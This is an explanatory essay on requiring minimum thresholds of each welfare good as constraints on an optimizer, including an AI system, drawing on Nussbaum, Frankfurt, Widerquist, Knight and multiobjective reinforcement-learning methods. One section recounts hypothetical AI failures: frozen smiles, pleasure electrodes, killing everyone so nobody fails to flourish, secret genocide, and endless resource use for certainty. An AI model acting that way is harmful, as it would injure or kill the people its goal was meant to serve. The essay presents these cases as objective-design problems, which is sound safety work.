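# Requiring enough of every welfare good: minimum thresholds as constraints on an optimizer

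## What does it mean to require enough of every good?

Requiring enough of every good is a rule for judging how well things go for people. Welfare goods are things that make a life go better in themselves, such as health, friendship, knowledge, autonomy or pleasure. Each good on the list has a threshold, or minimum, that counts as enough, and an outcome is acceptable only if every person reaches every threshold. The more familiar rule puts all the goods on one scale, adds them up and prefers the outcome with the largest sum. Adding allows substitution, meaning that more of one good makes up for less of another. A person with a great deal of pleasure could then rank as well off with no friends, no health and no say over her own life, an outcome that the minimums would make unacceptable.

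An optimizer is any system, human or artificial, that searches for the option ranking highest by a stated rule. A health ministry is one example, and an AI system that runs a health ministry is another. Any optimizer could follow a requirement to provide enough of every good. This requirement draws on two theories from moral philosophy, one about what is good for people and one about how much of it each person should have.

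### What is good for a person

Since Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), philosophers have usually sorted theories of well-being into three families. Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that pleasure outweighs pain. Desire theorists hold that it goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. Objective-list theorists hold that certain things are good or bad for us whether or not we want them, a definition that *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* quotes from Parfit. Aristotle and Martha Nussbaum are the usual examples.

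Rice (2013), in *Defending the Objective List Theory of Well-Being*, offers loving relationships, meaningful knowledge, autonomy, achievement and pleasure as candidates for the list. He describes the theory as pluralistic, because no single feature underlies all these goods, and objective, because they benefit people whatever their attitudes toward them. List theorists accept that pleasure is good for people but deny that it is the only thing that is good for them.

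The best-known argument against hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine of 1974. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry, the machine would give its user, for life, whatever experiences she found most valuable, such as writing a great novel or bringing about world peace. She would not know she was on it, and it would never break down. If pleasant experience were all that mattered, plugging in would be the obvious choice, but Nozick thought it would be a big mistake. Hedonists can grant that people recoil from the machine but attribute this to a habit of valuing things like novels and friendships for their own sake. A hedonist would welcome that habit, because people get more pleasure from such things when they pursue them that way. The debate remains more or less unresolved, and the entry cautions against dismissing hedonism because of the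 experience machine alone.

The machine is less of a problem for desire theories, since someone who wants to write a novel and only hallucinates writing one has not got what she wants. A harder case for them is John Rawls's example of a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options and wants above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. Desire theories imply that a life spent counting grass is the best life for her. Some philosophers accept this, while others conclude that wanting a thing is not what makes it good.

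Critics call list theories elitist because they imply that something can be good for a person who neither enjoys it nor wants it. The charge matters more if the list is given to a powerful optimizer, which might press friendship or knowledge on people who don't want them. List theorists have several replies, and each changes what a minimum would require. They can put autonomy on the list, as Rice does. Forcing the other goods on someone would then lower her autonomy, so a minimum on autonomy would limit such forcing. They can adopt a hybrid theory, on which the listed goods benefit a person only when she also enjoys or wants them, so a friendship she neither enjoys nor wants would not count toward the friendship threshold. Or they can argue that knowing what is good for someone does not by itself give anyone permission to impose it.

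Careful reflection is the only test for what belongs on the list, though the arguments for hedonism and desire theories rest on it too. Aristotle's check for completeness is that a list is missing something if adding another good would make people better off. Such a gap is serious for a scheme of minimums, because a missing good has no minimum.

A strict hedonist recognises only one welfare good, so for her "enough of every good" just means "enough pleasure". The requirement has its full meaning only on a list theory or something close to it. A hedonist might still adopt the minimums as a practical guide, because health and friends are dependable sources of pleasure. Accepting a list theory does not commit someone to minimums, since a philosopher can believe in five separate goods and still add them up with weights. Whether plenty of one good should make up for too little of another is a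 separate dispute.

### What it means to have enough

Sufficientarianism is the view that what matters in distribution is that everyone has enough. Harry Frankfurt gave its classic statement in a 1987 essay on economic equality, where he argued against people who think it bad in itself for some to have more money than others. If everyone had enough, he wrote, it would be "of no moral consequence whether some had more than others". *Sufficiency, Limits, and Multi-Threshold Views* (Hickey 2023) treats this line as one of the classic formulations of the view.

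Paula Casal pointed out in 2007 that sufficientarians usually make two claims. The positive thesis is that there are especially weighty reasons to bring people up to the threshold. The negative thesis is that people who have enough have no further claim to benefits, so no principle of fair distribution applies above the threshold. Suppose enough is 50, and one person has 20 while another has 80. The positive thesis implies that the case for helping the person at 20 is especially strong. Now suppose the two have 55 and 5,000. The negative thesis implies that the person at 55 has no claim to any of the other's surplus (the amount above the threshold). Hickey illustrates the worry about the negative thesis by comparing someone struggling to stay just above the threshold with a billionaire whose wildest dreams have come true. The negative thesis is much more contested than the positive one, and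 some sufficientarians, including Liam Shields, have given it up.

Requiring enough of every good depends only on the positive thesis. Many proposals for optimizers go further and make the threshold a hard constraint, a condition that every acceptable option must meet whatever else it offers. "Especially weighty" reasons can still be outweighed by enough opposing reasons, so a hard constraint is a stronger commitment than Frankfurt's or Casal's wording calls for, and it needs its own argument.

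### One threshold or several

Frankfurt's threshold was a level of money. With several goods, there is more than one way to set a threshold. Timmer (2021), in *Thresholds in Distributive Justice*, describes a threshold as dividing a continuum, such as levels of income or health, into ranges. To specify one fully, a theorist has to say at what level it lies, why reaching it is valuable, and how to allocate benefits above and below it. People can agree on a level but disagree about why reaching it is valuable. One person may want everyone's basic needs met because hungry populations are unstable, another because a life without those needs met is not decent.

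Requiring enough of every good means setting a separate threshold for each one, such as a minimum number of years of schooling and a minimum level of health. Timmer calls a view "horizontal" if it gives different goods their own thresholds, and "vertical" if it places two or more thresholds on the same continuum. For example, a government takes a vertical view if it sets one income threshold for bare survival and a higher one for a decent standard of living. The simplest design has a single threshold for the sum of everything good in a person's life.

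Some economists already favor a horizontal scheme, Kate Raworth's "Doughnut", a diagram with an inner ring of social minimums, such as health, education and employment, and an outer ring of ecological limits. A country can do well on education and still have a shortfall on employment. A shortfall is the distance below a threshold, and it is zero for anyone at or above the threshold. The Doughnut describes whole societies, however, and a national average can meet a minimum while millions of people fall below it. A requirement that each person have enough is therefore harder to meet.

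Timmer concentrates on single thresholds, arguing that whatever there is to say about several can be said by studying one. That seems right about what a threshold is, but less convincing about how to use several. The person further below the threshold is worse off when there is only one continuum, but with four, someone has to decide whether a person short of friends is worse off than a person short of health. The theory of a single threshold doesn't help with that decision.

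### Why anyone would give this rule to a machine

The proposal is meant to address a worry about powerful optimizers with simple goals. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, imagines a programmer who wants an AI to promote happiness and must define the word in code, ultimately through mathematical operators and memory addresses. Whatever definition she writes, the system may satisfy it in a way she never intended, which Bostrom calls perverse instantiation. An essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies goes through his examples. A system told to make people smile paralyses their facial muscles into permanent grins. When the programmer forbids it to interfere with the muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. A system told to make people happy implants electrodes in their pleasure centres. Programmers miss such solutions because human habits of thought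 filter them out, and a machine may have no such filter. Bostrom thinks a better grasp of language would not solve the problem, because a system can understand what its makers meant and still pursue what they wrote.

Separate minimums rule out the case of someone with electrodes in her pleasure centres, who has a great deal of one good and perhaps nothing of the others. Aliman and Kester (2019), in *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety*, make nearly this point. They observe that neither the frozen smiles nor the electrodes would plausibly satisfy a psychological measure of well-being with five parts (positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and achievement). But they also show that a system told to make all people flourish could kill everyone, since in an empty world nobody fails to flourish. It could also carry out a secret genocide until the few uninformed people left in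 later generations all flourish. Minimums have the same problem, because "Every person has at least 50 of each good" is trivially true of a world with no people in it. A designer would have to specify whom the minimums protect, presumably starting with everyone now alive, and add a rule against shrinking that group.

Recent proposals come from economics as much as from computer science. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) want AI to satisfice instead of optimize, that is, to meet "multiple non-substitutable thresholds simultaneously" without pushing any single objective to an extreme. Their main reason is that it is harder to imagine disaster from an AI told to get humanity into the Doughnut than from one told to maximize GDP. That is a reason to look into the idea, but Bostrom's point was that people are bad at imagining how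 a goal will go wrong. In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Ruan (2026) describes societal value as "non-compensatory at critical thresholds", which amounts to banning substitution below those thresholds. Ruan leaves the formal statement and the numbers for later work.

### A worked example

Suppose we have one person and four goods, each with a threshold of 50 in made-up units. An optimizer can bring about any of four outcomes.

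| Outcome | Pleasure | Health | Friendship | Autonomy | Total | Meets every minimum? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 300 | No |
| B | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 240 | Yes |
| C | 120 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 270 | Yes |
| D | 90 | 90 | 90 | 45 | 315 | No, short by 5 on autonomy |

Outcome A is the electrode case. An optimizer that maximizes the plain total picks D, or A if D is unavailable. Under the minimums, only B and C are acceptable, and they have the two lowest totals in the table. A single threshold on the total can't replace the separate minimums. A threshold of 200, which is four times 50, accepts all four outcomes, and a threshold of 300 accepts only A and D, the two that the minimums reject. Using both thresholds, as a vertical view would, still puts A in the top range.

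Minimums also have a practical advantage over a total, because the optimizer can check each good against its own threshold without an exchange rate between goods. Computing a total requires someone to decide, for example, how many units of health are worth one unit of friendship.

These numbers show four difficulties. One is how to set the thresholds. Nothing in the example justifies 50, and the result depends heavily on it. If every threshold were 45, D would be acceptable and would have the highest total of all the options. At 55, only B would be acceptable, and at 65 the optimizer would have no acceptable option.

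The cutoff excludes D because it falls five points short on autonomy, even though D beats B by 30 points on each of pleasure, health and friendship. It also excludes A, which lacks three goods altogether, and treats the two as equally unacceptable. Many people who are glad to see A excluded will hesitate to exclude D.

In outcome C, health, friendship and autonomy are exactly at the minimum of 50, and everything left over has gone into pleasure. An optimizer that satisfies the minimums first and then maximizes the total will always choose C over B. If the friendship score measures a proxy, such as the number of messages exchanged, the person in C may have no real friends.

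The last question is what to pursue once every minimum is met. B and C both pass, so the minimums give no reason to choose between them. Maximizing the total would mean choosing C, while a preference for balance would mean choosing B. O'Neill and colleagues would probably also choose B, since they say explicitly that satisficing does not mean stopping once the minimums are met. Even with no further goal, the machine may not stop. Bostrom argues that an AI told to make a million paperclips would never be completely certain it had made them, and would keep making more in case it had fallen short. By the same reasoning, a system whose only task was to keep one person's health at 50 could keep using resources to become slightly more certain that it had.

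## Should plenty of one good make up for too little of another?

A ban on substitution needs an argument, because people routinely trade one good for another. They accept a lower salary for a shorter commute, for example, and nobody thinks this is unjust. The main defences of the ban come from the capability approach, which the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed. A capability is something a person has a real opportunity to do or be, given her abilities and circumstances.

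### Dignity, freedom and basic needs

Nussbaum (2011), in *The Central Capabilities*, lists ten capabilities, among them bodily health, play, affiliation (living with and toward other people) and practical reason (planning one's own life). A decent government must bring every citizen above a threshold for each of the ten. Having a lot of one capability does not make up for lacking another, and neither does money. If a government violates a constitutional right to religious freedom, a citizen has a claim against it even if she is comfortable, well fed and secure in every other way. In *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements* (2003), Nussbaum wrote that a society without these guarantees is not fully just, "whatever its level of opulence".

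Nussbaum's premise is that some living conditions are worthy of human dignity and others are not. She admits that dignity is a vague idea, but it leads to different decisions than satisfaction does. A child with Down syndrome might be content without much schooling, but the court cases that opened public schools to such children relied at crucial points on dignity. The argument also needs the premise that dignity gives rise to a separate claim for each capability, so that plenty of one doesn't make up for too little of another. A critic could accept everything Nussbaum says about dignity and still think that it supports only one claim, to a life that is good enough overall. Nussbaum defends her list item by item. For play, she describes women who come home from a job to a second shift of housework and have no time left for anything else. The example shows how much play matters, but it doesn't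 quite show that nothing can make up for its loss.

In *Freedom from Duress*, Axelsen and Nielsen (2015) start from freedom instead. They say a person is under duress when she faces pressure in a central area of life that would impede any normal human being's success there. She has enough when she is free from such pressure in every central area. For some goods, but not others, how much she needs depends on what other people have. A decent flat is enough even if someone else owns a mansion. But one vote is not enough if aristocrats have two each, because the inequality itself lowers the other citizens' influence and standing.

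Axelsen and Nielsen compare two imaginary societies with equal welfare. In Succeedia, everyone has enough health, critical thought, respectful relationships and political freedom. In Squandaria, many people have too little of one of these, but superb opportunities for counting blades of grass make up the difference in welfare. They judge Succeedia the better society, and most readers will agree. But hardly anyone would put grass-counting on a list of welfare goods, so the example gives a reason not to let trivial goods make up for central ones, but leaves open whether one central good may make up for another.

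Their better example comes from Larry Temkin, a critic of sufficientarianism. Two people with plenty apply for a job, and the employer rejects one of them because of his race. If all goods sit on one scale, the rejected man still has enough, and a sufficientarian has no grounds to object. If each good has its own threshold, the damage to his social standing can leave him below one of them, however wealthy he is. Both goods are central here, and it still seems right not to let his wealth make up for his lost standing. The same two philosophers extend the point to politics in *Capabilitarian Sufficiency* (2017), where they argue that better health and nourishment cannot justify curtailing someone's political rights.

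Axelsen and Nielsen base this partly on incommensurability, the idea that no common scale measures the central goods. That premise is too weak to support the claim, because without a common scale nobody can show whether a woman's deep friendships outweigh her missing education. The goods are also just as incommensurable above the thresholds, where most people are happy to allow substitution. Axelsen and Nielsen's premise about freedom gives stronger support. They argue that successful lives take many forms, and that a person with only one route open to her is not free even if that route leads somewhere good. This explains why substitution is objectionable below the thresholds and harmless above them, provided the thresholds mark the point at which each route is open.

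Nielsen (2025) has since developed the idea into a book-length theory, the umbel view, named after a flower head whose stalks all spring from one stem. On this view, justice is fulfilled if and only if nobody is below the threshold in any relevant sphere of life. The chapter *Spheres, Capabilities, and Thresholds* proposes eight spheres: basic needs, health, education, meaningful work, political equality, community, social status and reasonable autonomy. Another chapter, *Multiple Threshold Sufficientarianism*, gives basic needs absolute priority, so no gain in another sphere outweighs a loss in basic needs. The other seven spheres have no fixed ranking among themselves.

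Giving basic needs priority over everything else requires a separate premise, that they are so urgent that no amount of other goods can make up for a shortfall in them. One argument for this premise is that a starving person can't make use of a school or a vote. The argument works well for severe shortfalls, but less well for someone who is slightly below the nutrition threshold and goes to school anyway.

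### People trade goods willingly

If people can sensibly accept too little of one good for the sake of another, it seems odd to forbid an optimizer to make the same trade for them. An ascetic, for example, gives up comfort and company for a life of prayer. A painter neglects her health and her friends for her work, and at seventy says she would do it again.

The usual reply is that the threshold should apply to the opportunity for a good, and the person should decide whether to take it. In an example Nussbaum borrows from Sen, a person who is fasting and a person who is starving are equally short of food, but only the person who is fasting could eat. Axelsen and Nielsen likewise hold that someone who declines an opportunity is not under duress, and that nobody may force her to take it. On this reading, the painter has enough friendship if she could have had friends. The reply also weakens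 the charge that list theories are elitist, since an optimizer that secures opportunities has no reason to push anyone into friendship.

This deals with the ascetic, but it makes the minimums harder to state, because a person can have each opportunity without having them all together. Nussbaum describes poor single mothers in the United States who must choose between good care for a child and a decent standard of living, because some welfare rules require them to take full-time work even where no good care exists. An official who checked the two opportunities one at a time would find both. Sen's definition of capability avoids this mistake because it refers to the *combinations* of things a person can achieve. A minimum on opportunity should therefore require that the person could live at least one life in which every good reaches its threshold. The painter passes that test if she could have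 had health and friends by painting less.

Some choices also destroy the opportunity to choose later, as hard drugs or a dangerous sport can. Nussbaum thinks her approach offers little guidance on many such cases and leaves them to politics. But she thinks governments may make schooling compulsory for children, because adults' capabilities depend on it. She also thinks governments may not charge people for respectful treatment, even a penny that the government gave them, and that nobody may contract into slavery. Richard Arneson, a persistent critic of sufficientarianism, would go further by having governments push people into healthy lifestyles. Nussbaum and Sen reject this because they value choice more highly. Anyone who agrees with Arneson about health has to face the original objection again, at least for that good.

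The painter's satisfaction at seventy is some evidence that art did make up for a lack of friendship in her life. Talking about opportunities doesn't refute that, but changes the question from how well her life went to what other people had to leave open to her. For a rule that constrains an optimizer, this seems the right question, because the painter chose her own trade-off and the person with electrodes in her pleasure centres may not have chosen hers. But it means giving up the idea that the thresholds measure how good a life is. Opportunities are also harder to observe than outcomes. Nussbaum infers that people in the Indian state of Gujarat are able to take part in politics from the fact that many of them do, but notes that a person may be fully able to vote and still stay at home.

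### What a minimum may cost

A hard constraint sets no limit on how much may be given up to meet it. Widerquist (2010), in *How the Sufficiency Minimum Becomes a Social Maximum*, derives the consequences from three assumptions: a society can provide enough income for all its healthy members; it cannot bring everyone up to the threshold in health and safety, even by spending everything it has; and further spending on health and safety would still bring some more people up to it. He offers no data for these assumptions, but they are hard to dispute for any society so far, since there are always rarer diseases to treat and harder accidents to prevent.

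Lowering the speed limit by one mile per hour slightly inconveniences drivers who already have enough, and slightly fewer people die or suffer serious injuries. If no surplus can outweigh a shortfall, a society must lower the limit, and keep lowering it until the roads are perfectly safe, cars have disappeared, or the damage to the economy would push more people below the threshold than the safer roads would save. It must also give up chocolate, because the vehicles that deliver it sometimes hit people. Eventually, harder and harder medical and safety cases use up all consumption above the threshold, leaving no one with more than the minimum.

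Widerquist argues against the negative thesis and has in mind a single threshold of overall welfare, but his argument also applies to separate minimums under absolute priority. By his second assumption, no option gives everyone enough health, so a hard constraint would leave an optimizer with no acceptable option. The natural fallback is to get as close as possible to enough health before considering anything else, which leads to the maximum. Having several goods makes the maximum less bleak. If abolishing cars left people unable to see friends or get to work, it would breach other minimums, so people would keep enough friendship and work and lose only their surplus. But each good added to the list also brings its own hard cases.

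Sufficientarians could limit the rule to poverty and leave out illness and accidents, but Widerquist replies that this is arbitrary, because illness can ruin a life as thoroughly as poverty. They could instead add a second, higher threshold, above which benefits stop mattering. Then the higher threshold becomes the maximum, and below it small benefits to many people who already have the basic minimum can again outweigh large benefits to a few who don't. Or they could accept the conclusion, but then anyone who thinks surplus is unimportant should be willing to give it all up, and Widerquist takes people's reluctance to do so as a sign that few really think it is.

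In *Enough is too much*, Knight (2021) reaches a similar result by looking at single choices. He sets the threshold at 100 units and gives four examples of what he calls excessiveness, in which giving absolute priority to bringing people up to 100 leads to a choice that looks wrong.

| What the rule neglects | Outcome it selects | Outcome it rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the benefit | 100 and 100 | 200 and 99 |
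| Number of people who benefit | Eleven people at 100 | Ten people at 200, one at 99 |
| Responsibility and desert | Hard workers at 100, idlers at 200 | Hard workers at 200, idlers at 99 |
| Distribution above the threshold | 300, 100 and 100 | 200, 200 and 99 |

In the second case, the rule would select the same outcome even if the ten people were billions. In the third, Knight stipulates that the hard workers deserve 200 and the idlers 90, so the rejected outcome already gives the idlers more than they deserve. A designer who doesn't want a machine to judge what people deserve can ignore that case. The fourth case doesn't depend on desert. The outcome the rule selects is about twice as unequal as the rejected one by the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. The person at the bottom has one more unit than in the rejected outcome, but one of the other two has 100 more and the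 other 100 fewer.

Arneson used the first two cases in a 2006 essay on capability thresholds, subtitled "'Good Enough' Is Not Good Enough." He objects that such thresholds direct nearly all concern to the people below them, whatever happens to everyone else. Knight adds that setting a separate threshold for each capability makes this problem worse, because a tiny shortfall in any one capability can then justify giving up a benefit of any size. Arneson's alternative has no threshold and balances total benefit against extra weight for the worse off and against what people are responsible for.

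The philosopher Roger Crisp replies that only non-trivial benefits should get absolute priority. The difference between 99 and 100 might then be too small to count. But this requires a cutoff between trivial and non-trivial benefits, which is no easier to defend than the original cutoff, because a minute increase can take a benefit from counting for almost nothing to outweighing any amount of surplus.

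The best case for absolute priority is one in which adding up small benefits leads to a terrible conclusion. In T. M. Scanlon's example, a worker is suffering electric shocks in a television transmitter room, and rescuing him would interrupt the World Cup final for a huge audience. Almost everyone would rescue him. Knight suspects that this is because the worker is an identifiable victim and the viewers are a faceless crowd. He gives the example of an airport that could replace a shabby terminal, which would save ten million passengers a year some queuing but predictably lead to a handful of serious injuries among construction workers. He thinks building it is permissible. Societies approve projects like that all the time, which is evidence that people don't hold to absolute priority in practice, but not that they are right. Knight's explanation of the transmitter case may also not persuade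 someone who would rescue an anonymous worker too.

Nussbaum may not be open to this criticism. Knight counts her among the absolutists because she calls a basic level of capability a necessary condition of justice. But that claim is about when a society is fully just, and it doesn't imply that every small step toward a threshold outweighs everything else. In 2003 she allowed that governments may have to set temporary priorities among the capabilities. In a 2015 talk, *Aspiration and the Capabilities List*, she said that no nation fully meets her list, so absolute priority would require every nation to stop spending on anything above the thresholds. Courts and parliaments can use some judgment in pursuing a demanding constitutional aim, but an optimizer with a hard constraint applies the threshold to every choice, so the objection fully applies to it.

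Knight suggests weighted sufficientarianism, which gives extra but limited weight to benefits below the threshold. Suppose a unit below the threshold counts *w* times as much as a unit above it, so that removing one unit of shortfall justifies losing up to *w* units of surplus. In his first case, raising the person at 99 to 100 means the other person loses 100 units of surplus, so the rule raises her only if *w* is greater than 100. Knight points out that a weight of 101 still selects the outcome he objects to, by 20,200 to 20,199.

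Weights also rank two outcomes that the minimums excluded in the earlier example with thresholds of 50: D (90 units of three goods and 45 of autonomy) and A (300 units of pleasure and nothing else). At a weight of 5, D scores 1,095, the balanced outcome B (60 of each good) scores 1,040, and A scores 500. Most people would probably want that order, but it depends on A having only 300 units of pleasure. With 900, A would score 1,100 and come first. At any fixed weight, an optimizer that can keep increasing pleasure can eventually make A score highest, and stopping such an optimizer was the main reason for having minimums. A designer could also limit how many points the surplus of any one good can add. With a limit of 50 points per good, A could never score more than 300.

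A weight with such a limit seems more defensible than either absolute priority or a plain sum, but it is more complicated. The designer must justify the weight and the limit as well as the thresholds, and must again set exchange rates between goods, which separate minimums had made unnecessary. Knight admits a version of this problem, since his weighted view needs a threshold, a formula that favors the worse off, and a further number that balances the two. The umbel view keeps absolute priority but confines it to basic needs, which reduces the possible losses elsewhere. The size of that reduction depends on where basic needs end and health begins, because Widerquist's accident victims might belong in either sphere.

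### When the minimums conflict

Poor parents in parts of India have kept their children out of school because the family needed the children's wages to survive. Whatever such parents choose, somebody falls below a threshold. In *The Costs of Tragedy* (2000), Nussbaum separates two questions about such cases: the "obvious question" of what to do, and the "tragic question" of whether any available option is free of serious moral wrongdoing. Cost-benefit analysis helps answer the obvious question but tends to hide the tragic one.

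She thinks the tragic question is worth asking because it prompts people to look for a way to remove the conflict. The state of Kerala, for example, introduced flexible school hours and a midday meal that more than made up for the lost wages. She says the program nearly eliminated illiteracy in the state, and India's Supreme Court later made the meal compulsory in all government schools. This is a good reply to anyone who treats a conflict between minimums as permanent, but it helps less with Widerquist's rare diseases, where no such solution may exist, or when someone has to choose immediately.

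Suppose a budget can't bring a person up to all of her minimums, and these are the only options. The units are made up, and the thresholds differ because the goods are measured on different scales.

| Option | Health (minimum 100) | Knowledge (minimum 50) | Friendship (minimum 20) | Total shortfall | Largest relative shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 100 | 30 | 5 | 35 | 75% |
| F | 80 | 50 | 10 | 30 | 50% |
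| G | 70 | 35 | 14 | 51 | 30% |
| H | 65 | 35 | 12 | 58 | 40% |

A rule that ranks health first selects E. Ranking the goods gives a definite answer and needs no common scale, but it repeats the problem of unlimited losses within the list of minimums, since one more unit of health would justify losing all of the person's friendship. Nussbaum prefers not to rank her ten capabilities by importance, because she considers all of them central. She allows priority for what Jonathan Wolff and Avner De-Shalit call a fertile functioning, one that tends to promote other capabilities. Her example is Vasanti, a woman in Gujarat who had left an abusive husband. A loan let her stay away from him, earn a living and take part in politics. This kind of priority is easier to justify, because it depends on evidence about which shortfall causes the others, and it can change from place to place.

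Minimizing the total shortfall selects F. This allows substitution below the thresholds again, because 20 units of health are now worth giving up for 20 units of knowledge and a little more friendship. The result also depends on the units. If the designer measured friendship in units one-tenth the size, making the minimum 200, the total shortfall would be 120 for F and 105 for G, and the rule would select G even though nothing about the person's life had changed.

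Dividing each shortfall by its threshold removes the units. Minimizing the largest relative shortfall then selects G, where the person is 30% short on everything. This keeps the optimizer from abandoning one good altogether, which is the purpose of minimums. However, the rule treats a 30% shortfall in health as being as bad as a 30% shortfall in friendship, though a person can survive the second more easily. The result is also very sensitive to the thresholds, since setting the friendship minimum too high will pull resources away from health.

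Sen argues that in tragic cases no option ranks above the others, so a good ranking will be incomplete. The umbel view also leaves the ranking incomplete for its seven non-basic spheres. Nussbaum agrees that a complete ranking is probably too much to ask for, but thinks the options in some tragic choices can be ranked. In Aeschylus's *Seven against Thebes*, Eteocles does a horrible wrong by choosing to kill his brother, but the alternative, the destruction of the city, is clearly worse. Axelsen and Nielsen concede that somebody must choose between helping a sick person and helping an uneducated one. They think this choice really is difficult, and that a theory that made it look easy would be less accurate. They may well be right, but they don't provide a method for choosing.

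An incomplete ranking still excludes some options. G is at least as good as H on every good and better on two, so H is excluded. E, F and G are each best on one good, so none of them ranks above the others. A person facing this choice can think it over or ask somebody, but an optimizer will pick whichever of the three its search finds first, unless its designer has provided for the case.

Repeated choices can also leave the optimizer with a worse option than it started with. Suppose it has G and may switch to any option that is not worse than its current one. It can switch from G to E, because neither ranks above the other, and then from E to H for the same reason, even though H is worse than G. The designer can prevent this by having the optimizer record the options it has given up and reject anything worse than one of them. This rule still leaves the choice between E, F and G open. The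 person whose health, knowledge and friendships are at stake has the best claim to make that choice, for the same reason that the painter was entitled to make hers.

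## How is a minimum on each good written into an optimizer?

For an optimizer to follow the rule "everyone should have enough of every good", its designer has to turn the rule into a formula that can compare any two options. The four usual ways to do this give different results even in the simple example from earlier, in which every threshold was 50. Outcome A had 300 units of pleasure and nothing else, B had 60 of each good, C had 120 of pleasure and 50 of each other good, and D had 90 of every good except autonomy, of which it had 45.

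In the formulas below, *x* is an option, *g*ᵢ(*x*) is the amount of good *i* that the person has under that option, and *t*ᵢ is the threshold for that good.

### A hard constraint

maximize *f*(*x*), subject to *g*ᵢ(*x*) ≥ *t*ᵢ for every good *i*

The optimizer discards every option that falls below any threshold, which removes A and D, then picks the remaining option with the highest *f*. The function *f* measures whatever the designer wants more of once the minimums are met. If *f* is the plain total, C beats B by 270 to 240. If *f* is the amount of the person's scarcest good, B beats C by 60 to 50.

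*Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that shows how much stricter a constraint is than a penalty. A mining company has contracts to deliver a fixed amount of ore, but it could move most of its workers to exploratory digging, which might pay far more. If the contracts are an "inviolable" constraint, no possible payoff justifies a breach, whereas a large enough payoff can outweigh a penalty in the objective. Managers may well find the constraint too restrictive for ore, but the reason for setting a minimum on health or autonomy is to rule out that kind of trade.

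The hard constraint gives no answer when every option violates it. If only A and D are available, the optimizer discards both, although almost anyone would choose D. A designer who uses this formula therefore needs a fallback.

### Minimizing the total shortfall

minimize the sum, over all goods, of max(0, *t*ᵢ − *g*ᵢ(*x*))

The expression max(0, …) means the larger of zero and the gap, so a surplus of one good can't cancel a shortfall in another. A scores 150 because it is 50 short on each of three goods. D scores 5, and B and C both score 0. If only A and D are available, the rule picks D. If all four are available, B and C tie.

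The designer can break the tie by maximizing *f* among the options with the smallest total shortfall. With the plain total as *f*, this picks C from the full list and D from the short one, and it agrees with the hard constraint whenever that constraint can be met. But it gives absolute priority to reducing shortfalls, so it faces Knight's objection that a tiny reduction would justify any loss of surplus.

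Goal programming, a method familiar to engineers and planners, is closely related to this rule. *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) describes it as one of the oldest and most widely used methods for decisions with several criteria. The planner sets a target for each goal, records shortfalls and overshoots separately, and minimizes a weighted sum of the two. The planner can also divide each deviation by its target, as in the earlier budget example.

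To express a minimum, the usual formula must put zero weight on overachievement. The weighted version in *A Multicriteria Macroeconomic Model with Intertemporal Equity and Spatial Spillovers* (2019) penalizes deviations on either side of the target, which makes sense for a target such as a balanced budget. But with equal weights on both sides, B scores 40, C 70, D 125 and A 400, so B wins because it has the smallest surplus, and a life with exactly 50 of every good would beat it.

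*Sufficientarian Grading Rules and Rankings* (Basili, Savaglio and Vannucci, 2026) uses a measure with a similar flaw. The measure gives a distance of zero to anyone who has enough. For anyone else, it counts the steps, up or down, between what she has and the nearest combination of minimums. With steps of one unit, a person with 50 of three goods and 45 of autonomy is 5 steps away. The person in D has the same autonomy and more of everything else, yet she is 125 steps away, because each of her three surpluses adds 40. The paper states that having more of a good never lowers an outcome in its rankings, but it can under this definition, though not under the plain shortfall formula.

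### Ranking the goods and clipping them

compare min(*t*ᵢ, *g*ᵢ(*x*)) one good at a time, in order of importance; compare the last good by its full amount

This rule is called thresholded lexicographic ordering. In the version defined by Tercan and Prabhu (2024) in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, the designer ranks the goods and gives each one except the last a threshold. The optimizer clips every amount above a threshold down to the threshold, so if the threshold for health is 50, 90 units count as 50. It then compares two options on the most important good and moves to the next good only if they tie. The ordering is called lexicographic because words in a dictionary are ordered the same way, with the next letter used only when the earlier ones match.

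If autonomy comes last, A is eliminated on health, and B, C and D tie with clipped scores of 50 on each of the other three goods. B then wins on autonomy with 60, against 50 for C and 45 for D. If pleasure comes last, A is eliminated on health and D on autonomy, and C beats B on pleasure by 120 to 60. Choosing the last good therefore means choosing which good to maximize above the minimums. A designer who doesn't want to single out one good can clip all four and put the plain total last, which selects C.

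Even though the last good has no threshold, the rule will choose an option that meets all four minimums if one exists, because it maximizes the last good among the options that meet the other three. Tercan and Prabhu similarly observe that when all the thresholds can be reached together, their order of importance stops mattering and the problem becomes an ordinary one with hard constraints. When they can't, the designer can start with the most important constraint and add the others in order of importance until no option satisfies them all.

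The ranking decides the choice in exactly those cases. In the earlier budget example, where no option met every minimum, putting health first selects option E, putting knowledge first selects F, and putting friendship first selects G. *An Efficient Application of Goal Programming to Tackle Multiobjective Problems* (2025) describes a version of goal programming with the same property, in which deviations from a higher-ranked goal count as infinitely more important than deviations from a lower-ranked one. Clipping at least ends this priority once the more important good reaches its threshold.

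For some tasks a ranking is easy to defend. In *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Li and Czarnecki (2018) wanted a self-driving car to secure safety before considering traffic rules or comfort. They used reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. They trace thresholded ordering to Waltz's work on optimization, which Gábor and colleagues brought into reinforcement learning.

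The rule is simple to apply to a list of four outcomes but harder to apply in a system that acts over many steps. A standard method called Q-learning estimates how much reward will follow from each action by adding the immediate reward to the estimate for the next situation, but clipped amounts don't add up in this way. Tercan and Prabhu give the example of a maze in which the main objective is to reach the exit and the second is to avoid bad tiles. The only reward for the main objective comes at the exit, and the method discounts later rewards, so only the last move before the exit reaches the threshold. Everywhere else the main objective looks unmet, so the system ignores the bad tiles. If the designer removes the discounting, every move reaches the threshold, and the system has no reason to go to the exit.

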